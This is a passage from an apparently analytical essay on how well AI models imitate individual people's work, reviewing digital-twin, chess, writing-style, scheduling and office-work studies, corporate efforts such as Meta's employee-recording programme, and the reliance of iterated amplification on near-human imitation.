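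Researchers at Columbia University found something similar with *digital twins*, which are models that answer as particular people. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions so that anyone could build twins of them. In an early test, the twins had a normalised score of 88%. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier answers in its prompt.

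The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers made more difference to how well the twins distinguished between people, but the average correlation was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins correctly predict which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

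The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 measures. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. They also tended to correctly answer factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong.

Park and colleagues got better results on this point. With both the interview and the survey, their simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. This may be partly because they used a newer model, although Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly used a person's attitudes to predict other attitudes from the same survey, while the Columbia studies asked about new subjects, such as hiring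 by algorithm. The failure in the money games fits this explanation. If it is right, H's records should be a good guide to how H will handle the next request to move a call, but not to how H would react to something new.

### A model trained on experiments

The digital twins had information about people, but most were not trained on how people behave. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried such training by fine-tuning a Llama model on Psych-101, which contains more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices, which is a form of behaviour cloning. The study measured fidelity to the participants in general more than to any one of them. The model usually predicted new participants' choices better than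 models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments.

Critics of Centaur mostly object to the claim that it is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it provides no mechanism for how people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could get the same score if researchers compare only their outputs.

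Someone who wants an assistant can reasonably care only about its outputs, as long as it faces situations like those in its training data. In new situations it may fail without warning, like the assistant that had learned to wait for H's flag before moving a call. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1. This may be because Centaur started from a weaker language model, but its training on human choices wasn't enough to make up for that.

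### Predicting a player's next move

Chess allows a cleaner test, because every move is recorded and a model can learn from human games without rewards. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks, each trained on games by players in one rating band. Maia predicts the move a player of that strength would make from the position and the moves leading up to it. Its best accuracy was just over 52%, far above that of strong chess programs. Those programs look for the best move, and people often play another one. Letting Maia search ahead, as strong programs do, tended to make its predictions worse.

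Nobody knows how close 52% is to the highest accuracy possible. Players rarely meet the same position twice after the opening, so researchers can't measure their consistency as they can by repeating a survey. But the figure can still rise. *Maia-2* (2024), a single network that takes both players' ratings into account, predicts moves, including most kinds of mistake, more accurately than the earlier versions.

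These models copy players of a certain strength. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, Kleinberg and Anderson (2020) fine-tuned Maia on the games of one player at a time, which significantly improved its predictions of that player's moves. The fine-tuned models could also identify who had played a given set of moves, so they had learned more about each player than a precise estimate of strength. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individuals by giving each player a separate *embedding*, a list of numbers that the shared network uses to imitate that player's style.

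Maia's results support the hope that a model with broad training needs only a little more training to copy a particular person. But chess is a relatively easy test, because players can see the whole position, most positions have only a few dozen legal moves, and an active online player leaves a record of thousands of games. Even so, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) calls modeling individual champions of the past an open challenge.

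### A month on the phone

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the recording software on H's computer. They collected screenshots of a month of phone use from each of 20 people, 1,800 hours in all, and used a model to turn them into written descriptions of more than 360,000 actions. They trained a separate predictor, called LongNAP, for each person. LongNAP works in four steps.

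1. It reads the person's recent actions and writes down what the person seems to be doing.
2. It uses this note to search its earlier notes about the same person.
3. It predicts the next several actions.
4. During training, another model compares the prediction with what the person did and gives a score from 0 to 1, which serves as the reward.

This is reinforcement learning, but the reward is for resembling the person instead of completing a task, so the measure is still fidelity. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or higher, rising to 26% among those it was most confident about. Even a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a close match. One prediction that scored 0.52 included the right cricket match and the right work dashboard but got much of the order wrong.

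LongNAP's average score was 79% higher than ordinary supervised fine-tuning achieved on the same people, and 39% higher than the best model that was only prompted. Behaviour cloning on one person's records therefore did worse than showing a model some of them in a prompt, the reverse of what happened with chat messages. Cloning may work better for style, which appears in every message, than for plans, which a model has to infer from scattered events.

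An assistant's task is easier than these low scores suggest. A phone user can do almost anything next, but a client's email narrows the choices considerably. H's assistant has to answer the email as H would, and doesn't need to guess that H will check the cricket afterwards.

A fairer test would use decisions from H's job. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, separates the quality of the work from whose judgment it reflects. It recommends testing a copy on cases it hasn't seen, in which the person made a decision from comparable information. The test should then compare the copy with an ordinary assistant that knows H's preferences, because if the two agree with H equally often, the copy has learned nothing about H's judgment beyond those preferences.

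## Tests on writing, scheduling and office work

The assistant in Cotra's example writes emails and puts together meeting schedules. Researchers have tested models on writing and scheduling separately, and on larger pieces of office work. Most of these tests measure whether the model completes the task, though the writing studies also measure how closely it imitates a person.

### Imitating a novelist

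*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

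The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to produce the passage from the description. This is behaviour cloning, with the description as the situation and the author's text as the action. They excluded the test passages from the training data.

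Readers then chose between a writer's imitation and a model's without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers, though none judged their own work, and 516 college graduates were the general readers. The table shows how often they chose the model's version. The percentages in its first row are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| | Closer to the author's style: experts | Closer to the author's style: general readers | Better written: experts | Better written: general readers |
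|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given only a prompt | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

GPT-4o had been through reward training before this study, but the fine-tuning used only demonstrations, so most of the difference between the rows is probably due to imitation. Fine-tuning also removed the usual signs of machine writing. A detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI and 3% of those written after fine-tuning.

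The amount of text an author had published made little difference to the results. Judging by the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, training on a typical author used about three million tokens. H would type that much in about fifteen months at 5,000 words a day.

However, the test compared the model only with other imitators, not with the author. The model also received a description of everything that happened in the passage, so it only had to decide how to tell it. When H answers a client's invitation, deciding whether to accept is often harder than wording the reply.

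### Imitating an ordinary person

Most people who want an assistant to write like them will give it a few old emails. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for 400 ordinary writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received five examples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, then had to write the sixth text in that person's style. Software judged the results.

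One classifier, trained to recognise the writers, listed the five most likely to have written each text. A commercial detector classified each text as human-written or not. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash and for texts the people wrote themselves.

| | Emails: no examples | Emails: five examples | Emails: real | Blogs: no examples | Blogs: five examples | Blogs: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
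| Right author among the top five | 29% | 60% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 96% |
| Detector says human | 2% | 54% | 99% | 1% | 19% | over 99% |

A third program compared each generated text with the original to predict whether the same person had written both. It attributed both texts to the same person for about 96% of the emails but only about 20% of the blog posts. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured writing such as email but do poorly at informal writing.

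The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because models that had seen none of the person's emails already scored about 85%. The generated email covered the same subject as the original, which probably made the program more likely to attribute both to the same author. The classifier is a better test, and it still attributed the real emails much more easily than the generated ones.

Increasing the number of examples from two to ten changed little. Choosing examples on the same subject as the new email lowered the classifier's success rate from 69% to 36%. An assistant that looks up H's earlier emails about a hotel booking may therefore get the hotel right but sound less like H.

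The two studies mostly tested different things, though their results seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues showed each model five short texts without changing its weights, while Chakrabarty and colleagues' best models had trained on everything an author had published. When Chakrabarty and colleagues relied on prompting, their expert readers were unimpressed too. Famous authors are also easier to imitate, since a base model has probably trained on their books, or at least on many reviews of them, whereas it has never trained on H's emails, and beating another imitator is a lower standard than matching the person's own writing.

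For H, the obvious approach is to fine-tune on a year or two of sent mail. In the studies of private messages, friends preferred copies that combined fine-tuning with old messages, which supports this approach. Newer models may need less help to match a person's style. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes documents that match a user's own style, but this is a product description, not a test result.

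### Arranging a meeting

Suppose the client wants an hour with three colleagues next week. H begins with the constraints people have stated, such as working hours and existing appointments. H also knows some unstated ones, such as that the client dislikes mornings and that two of the colleagues should not meet before lunch. One colleague offers Wednesday, another accepts, and the first withdraws the offer. On Tuesday night an airline cancels the client's flight, and H has to start again, now working around four other meetings.

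*NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, covers only constraints stated in the task. In one example, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00. A short conventional program could instantly find the answer, 9:30. Harder versions involve up to seven people, according to *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

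Language models did poorly on calendar problems in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about half of them, even when its prompt had room for many examples. On a related test of planning trips between cities, it scored 34.8% and GPT-4 scored 31.1%. One remedy was to give models tools. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, describes systems that look up each person's calendar and build the plan from the results.

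Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI lists organising a calendar among the routine jobs GPT-6 Astra can do by operating a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, the model scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulation. This is good evidence that the model can carry out the steps of a job on screen, but it doesn't show whether it would choose the same calendar slot as H.

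The benchmark scores 9:30 as correct, even though it would be the wrong time for a client who dislikes mornings. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and can continue with other parts of the work while it waits for a reply. This is sensible behaviour for a new assistant, and it could make up for the missing record of the phone calls about mornings. However, asking would not be an imitation of H, because H never had to ask.

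A test of fidelity would have to use H's real calendar. It could take past requests for which several slots were free, hide the slot H picked, and count how often the model picks the same one. This test would still leave out the negotiation, in which the model's first proposal affects every later reply.

### Larger pieces of work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark takes its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who average 14 years of experience. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of the finished work.

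*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Each agent received the freelancer's instructions and input files. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

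The gap between the benchmarks has persisted as models have improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's work beat or tied with the professional's 84.9% of the time on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 6.3% for the same model on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
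| Comparison | A professional's version of the same task | The freelancer's finished project |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus, spring 2026 versions | 80.3% (Opus 4.7) | 8.3% (Opus 4.8) |
| Highest of these published results | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The freelance projects are longer, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Length may not explain the results, though, because the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as the human's working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music. This doesn't settle whether errors accumulate, since the time a person needs is a poor measure of how many steps a model takes.

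The kind of work probably matters more. The freelance projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio editing, which require an agent to operate specialist software and check the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as closer to writing, web search and administration. In their own study, evaluators judged 46% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

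Some failures are hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An automated judge calibrated on older AI models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. Like the crowd workers who rated copies of ChatGPT, the judge could be misled by work that only looked professional.

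H's job has more in common with GDPval than with animation, which favours the optimistic figure. But most emails are plain text, and the first round of GDPval gives some reason for caution about that format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on presentations and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. The 84.9% for GPT-5.5 covers all formats together, so it doesn't show how much the plain-text results have improved.

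Both benchmarks also leave out much of an assistant's work. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores on such tests rise. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

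### Working inside one organisation

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the graders applied the standards they use for colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average score of 65%.

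That is a large improvement on an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher to automate his own job, in which AI failed every task. But the 65% is an average score against a list of requirements, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the work was ready to use. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may take a colleague nearly as long to fix as to write.

Cotra's A[0] also needs to handle a wide range of tasks, so it matters whether models improve at all of them or only at a few. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If the same holds for H's duties, an assistant should also get better at the duties it does worst, although they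 may remain its weakest.

Comparisons with people are becoming harder to find for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark, instead of the share of wins and ties against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494, so under the Elo formula, Sol's work should win about 81% of comparisons with its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on a later version with 1,866, practically level with Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro. These ratings compare the quality of the models' work, but don't measure how often that work would satisfy someone who employs a human assistant.

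### Right once and right every time

An employer also needs to know whether an assistant that handles a request correctly once will do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times, without tools.

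The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If $c$ of the six answers to one question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts scores 5/15, or one third, on that question, compared with 1 for six correct answers. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions.

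The last column below shows what the strictest score would be if each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

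The models do better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions, some of which they get wrong every time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. In an office, H can learn that the assistant always misreads a certain kind of chart and check those charts personally, but H can't guard in this way against a mistake that turns up one time in six on a routine request.

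Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary requests should produce fewer errors. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, which matter less for someone who mainly reads email. Even on text-only questions, though, the best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure.

Four people also tried one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, a lower rate than the best models achieved on a single try. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. They didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the strictest score.

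People and models clearly make different kinds of mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Today's assistants don't share H's weaknesses as a faithful copy would, so a colleague who knows when to double-check H's work would often check the wrong things in an assistant's work.

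### How much of this comes from imitation

The high scores on office work do not show that imitation is enough, because the models that earned them were also trained with rewards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", but does not say how much of that training used demonstrations and how much used rewards. The company's tables compare finished models with each other, not with the same models before reward training.

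Reasoning before answering makes it even harder to tell how much of a model's performance comes from imitation. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% on the strictest measure when it reasoned at length and 8.0% when it answered immediately. People's written work contains some reasoning to imitate, but developers also use rewards to train models to reason well. A large part of an assistant's reliability could therefore come from rewards even if its knowledge of office work comes from human text.

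Low scores are easier to interpret. The agents on the Remote Labor Index were trained by both imitation and reward. Claude Fable 5 also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts, and it still failed at about five projects in six. Unless reward training damaged some of its abilities, imitation alone would probably have done no better with the same data. Imitation might have done better with different data, because ordinary training text contains few records of architects and animators at work.

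GDPval's scores also contain a sign that the models are not close copies of the professionals. A perfect copy would win as often as it lost. If judges called a share $t$ of comparisons a tie, the copy would win or tie

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

of the time. To reach GPT-5.5's 84.9% this way, about 70% of comparisons would have to be ties. If ties are less common than that, GPT-5.5 is beating the professionals more often than it loses to them, which a copy of them wouldn't do.

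Chakrabarty and colleagues' study comes closest to isolating imitation, because it compares models before and after training on one person's work. Researchers could apply the same design to office work by fine-tuning a base model on a professional's past projects, with no rewards at any stage, and then giving the next project to both the model and the professional.

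## Attempts by companies to train assistants on recorded work

Facebook tried something close to Cotra's proposal three years before she described it. In August 2015 it launched M, an assistant in its Messenger app that would book restaurants, buy gifts, arrange travel and handle almost any other request a user typed. Human operators did most of the work, and Facebook hoped that software would learn from them and gradually take over.

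M never reached more than a few thousand people in California, and Facebook closed it in January 2018. *Facebook's Virtual Assistant M Is Dead. So Are Chatbots* (Griffith and Simonite, 2018) quoted an estimate from someone familiar with the project that M had never passed 30% automation. It also reported that M's leaders had admitted the year before that the problem was harder than they had expected. Facebook itself said it had started M to learn what people wanted from an assistant and would use the lessons elsewhere.

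The 30% is hard to interpret. If a typical request took five steps and software could do each one 80% of the time, it would complete only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of requests without help. So M's software may have been good at most steps and still needed an operator for most requests.

Automating 30% of requests left too much work for human operators. If a million people each made one request a day, and each request that software couldn't finish took an operator ten minutes, Facebook would need about 14,600 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. At 90% automation it would still need about 2,100. A million people would have been a small fraction of Messenger's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

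M is weak evidence of what imitation can do now, because it launched before the transformer existed and its software started with nothing like a modern base model's knowledge.

### Scheduling in small pieces

In *Calendar.help*, Microsoft researchers Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017) describe an assistant that only scheduled meetings. People copied it into an email when they wanted one arranged, and it scheduled thousands over a year of real use.

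The system divided common requests into very small jobs, such as finding out from an email how long the meeting should last. Software did the jobs it could, and workers did the rest, including much of the reading, by answering one question at a time. Requests that fitted none of the prepared workflows went to a trained human assistant, who handled the entire task.

This is a good way to collect demonstrations because the worker sees only the email, so the record contains everything the answer was based on. Zisselman and colleagues later got a similar benefit by hiding the hole from people who were inserting pegs. But the worker has never met the client and can't know that the client dislikes mornings unless somebody wrote it down. Software trained on these answers might arrange meetings very well, but not as H would.

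### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026 Meta began recording employees as they worked. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) captures US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their computers, and occasional snapshots of their screens. An internal memo said that Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work".

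Other remarks suggest a larger ambition. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that agents would "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed it. He wanted the agents to learn from the cases where people had felt the need to step in. This is close to DAgger, because the corrections would come from situations the agent itself had got into, but DAgger asks the demonstrator about every situation. If Meta treated the absence of a correction as approval, an employee who missed a double booking would be teaching the agent that double bookings are acceptable.

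WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Using a dropdown menu doesn't require unusual intelligence, so his argument makes more sense if Meta also hoped to copy which options its employees chose.

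Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported in May that Meta's MCI tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites, and that some employees had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. One employee analysed the tool's log files and found that it also had access to code changes, web addresses and text copied to the clipboard. She concluded that the data was enough to build "a complete behavioral model" of someone doing office work. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it was interested in how people interact with computers, not in what was on their screens.

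Meta's collection was probably large. If 10,000 employees had the tool running for eight 40-hour weeks, Meta would have 3.2 million hours, or 80 times the contractors' recordings that Standard Intelligence used to train the labelling model behind FDM-1. Meta would also have the actual keystrokes instead of having to infer them from video. But it would have only 320 hours for each employee, which are unlikely to include a job that comes up once a year.

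Meta also told employees that it would separate the data from information identifying them, so it could not look up or delete one person's records. That may protect privacy, but it makes the records a poor basis for copying a particular person. A model trained on them would learn how Meta's employees as a group use a computer. If the separation also broke the link between each person's records from one week to the next, the model couldn't learn how anyone manages a three-week project.

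### Objections, a leak and a suspension

Employees objected immediately. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth told one of them that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. He also confirmed that Gmail was among the approved apps and advised anyone concerned not to check personal email at work. That same week, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared they were training their replacements.

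European staff were exempt because of privacy law, but if someone in Dublin emailed a colleague in California, MCI could still record the email when it arrived. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB told Paul and Sterling that using such messages to train AI was incompatible with the purpose for which people had written them.

Meta made small concessions at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), citing The Information, reported that employees could now pause the tracker for 30 minutes and that some could request an exemption.

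Three weeks later an employee found that everyone at the company could access the collected data. WIRED reported that the exposed tables held private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. On 22 June Meta said it was pausing the programme. It also said it had no indication of improper access, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Bosworth admitted to staff that the tool had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

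By September more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against MCI. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended, and that participation would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not explained whether it had trained any model on the data, so the privacy failure is not evidence of how well or badly a model could learn from such records.

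### What a screen recording leaves out

Even a perfectly secure MCI would miss much of what H does. A click is hard to interpret without an image of what H was clicking on, and occasional snapshots will often miss it. FDM-1 learned from continuous video for this reason. Meta could probably teach a model to open a dropdown menu without data on what the menu was for. But to teach the model which option to pick, Meta would need the content of the screen, which employees most wanted to keep private.

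Screen recordings also leave out conversations held away from the computer. For example, H hears in the corridor that a colleague is about to resign, and leaves her off next month's travel booking. The recording shows only a list with one name missing. This is another case of the imitation gap, because even ten more years of screen recordings would not reveal why H left her off.

Recordings also omit reasons that nobody says aloud. Suppose a client sends an angry email and H decides to let him calm down for a day. On the screen, H opens the email, closes it and goes on to something else, exactly as H does with a newsletter. A model might learn to ignore angry clients, or it might learn that some emails get a reply the next day, but the recording contains little that distinguishes these cases. A lot of good office work consists of not doing something, which a log of clicks and keystrokes captures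 especially poorly.

H also acts on memories that the recordings may not capture. For example, H sees two surnames on a dinner list, remembers a lawsuit from years ago and puts the guests at different tables. A base model's training data may include the lawsuit if newspapers covered it. If the quarrel was private, the recordings will show only that H moved somebody from table four to table nine.

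Letting employees pause the tracker biases the recordings. WIRED gives scheduling a personal appointment as an example of when they could switch it off. Such tasks are a distraction for most of Meta's staff but are a personal assistant's job. A model trained on the remaining recordings would have the fewest examples of the most delicate work. People may also act more carefully when they know the software is running, and the model would then copy that behaviour.

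A company could ask employees to explain their decisions aloud, or record their meetings and phone calls. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, demonstrations with visible reasoning taught much more than actions alone, which suggests that explanations would help. But explanations take time, and people often can't say why they did something. Recording every call would provoke more opposition than MCI did.

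### Macrohard, the human emulator

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the stated goal closest to Cotra's assumption. In August 2025, Musk announced Macrohard as a software company staffed entirely by AI. By February 2026 it was one of xAI's four main areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Toby Pohlen, who led Macrohard at the time, wanted a real-time "human emulator" that could do anything a human can do on a computer, including using advanced engineering and medical tools.

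Pohlen's description of the emulator is about range and task success, and doesn't require the system to work as any particular person would. *Elon Musk Says AI Will Simulate Entire Companies* (Law, 2026) reports that the team wanted to imitate people at the screen because between 80% and 95% of software has a graphical interface, so an agent that can only type commands can't use most of it. The screen-based emulator was still in development at that point, but xAI's staff were already using and praising a model that worked through typed commands.

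In March Musk presented a joint design with Tesla, his car company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft*, Grok, xAI's language model, directs the work, while an agent built by Tesla processes live video of the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. The agent would run on Tesla's own AI4 chip, with Nvidia servers for the heavier computation.

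Separating planning from execution makes sense for imitation. Moving a mouse to a button is a short, common skill that recordings show completely, so a model can probably learn it from them. The recordings are least useful for learning to decide what the client needs, and this design leaves that decision to a language model.

At about the same time, the project was losing staff. Pohlen had left 16 days after Musk announced his appointment. Business Insider reported that more than 20 engineers had left the company or changed teams, and that xAI had suspended a data project employing 600 contractors. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Macrohard as reportedly on "pause", while Musk said he was rebuilding xAI from the foundations. In October, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin,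 2026) reported that Musk said the AI unit, now part of SpaceX, will become SpaceXSI. It is unclear how much of Macrohard survives.

### Reading projects that stopped

M was expensive and early, a data leak stopped MCI, and Macrohard lost its staff. None of the three ended with a published test of whether a model trained on a person's recorded work could do that person's next task, so they should not be counted as failures of imitation.

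Companies have little reason to publish such a test when it goes badly. The best figure for M came from an unnamed source, and much of what outsiders know about MCI came from employees who leaked documents. Other firms may have tried the same thing and given up without saying so. Companies might not disclose a success either. Meta could add recordings to a much larger set of training data and sell a better agent without ever mentioning that the recordings helped. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence for or against the method.

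These cases mostly show what companies think they lack. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that the biggest obstacle to many new abilities was a shortage of data, and that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere". Two years later, Meta was willing to anger thousands of its own employees to get such data. It presumably believed that training on internet text and with rewards had left its models with a real gap in computer use. The cases also show that concerns about consent and security can limit the supply of recordings before anyone finds out how much a model could learn from them.

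### Dots and Muse

Companies have meanwhile brought personal assistants to market using a different approach. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and can act without being asked. Meta has a competing agent called Muse.

The release of these agents doesn't show how much imitation contributed to them. OpenAI trains its recent models with rewards as well as on human text, and Meta has not confirmed whether it used MCI's recordings to train any of its models.

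Neither product is first trained to reproduce a particular person's work, as A[0] is. A user who connects a mailbox may give the agent years of old messages to consult, but this is closer to the prompted copies in the friendship experiments than to training on one person's behaviour. The user also wants something different from what Cotra assumed. Someone who asks a Dot to rebook a cancelled flight wants a good seat at a fair price, and is unlikely to object if the agent finds one they would have missed.

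## What imperfect imitation does to the safety schemes that assume it

In iterated amplification, a model that found a better flight than H would have found would be departing from the plan.

### The loop and the tree

Iterated amplification works as follows.

1. H trains a first model, A[0], by imitation.
2. H takes on a larger job with many copies of A[0], giving each copy a part and combining their answers. This is the *amplify* step.
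3. A new model, A[1], learns to give the team's answers by itself. This is the *distil* step.
4. H works with copies of A[1], and the loop repeats.

Suppose the client asks whether to hold the annual conference in Lisbon. H splits the question into 20 parts, such as hotel prices, flights and visas, and gives each part to a copy of A[0]. After training, A[1] can answer a question of this size directly, so H can take on a job made up of 20 such questions. H's first team does the work of 21 people, the second does the work of 421 (H plus 20 teams of 21), and the third does the work of 8,421.

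Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(*M*) to mean a human H answering a question with the help of a model *M*. *Imitative amplification* repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). With perfect imitation, *M* would eventually become identical to Amp(*M*). It would then answer as H would with the help of copies of H, who could each consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this imaginary tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. HCH is attractive because it contains only people, so researchers can judge its safety by thinking about what people would do with the right instructions.

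The loop uses near-human imitation in several places. A[0] copies H, and each later model copies a whole team. To save H's time, a model can also stand in for H inside the team, for example on questions where the model is confident. The argument from HCH treats every member of the tree as if it were H.

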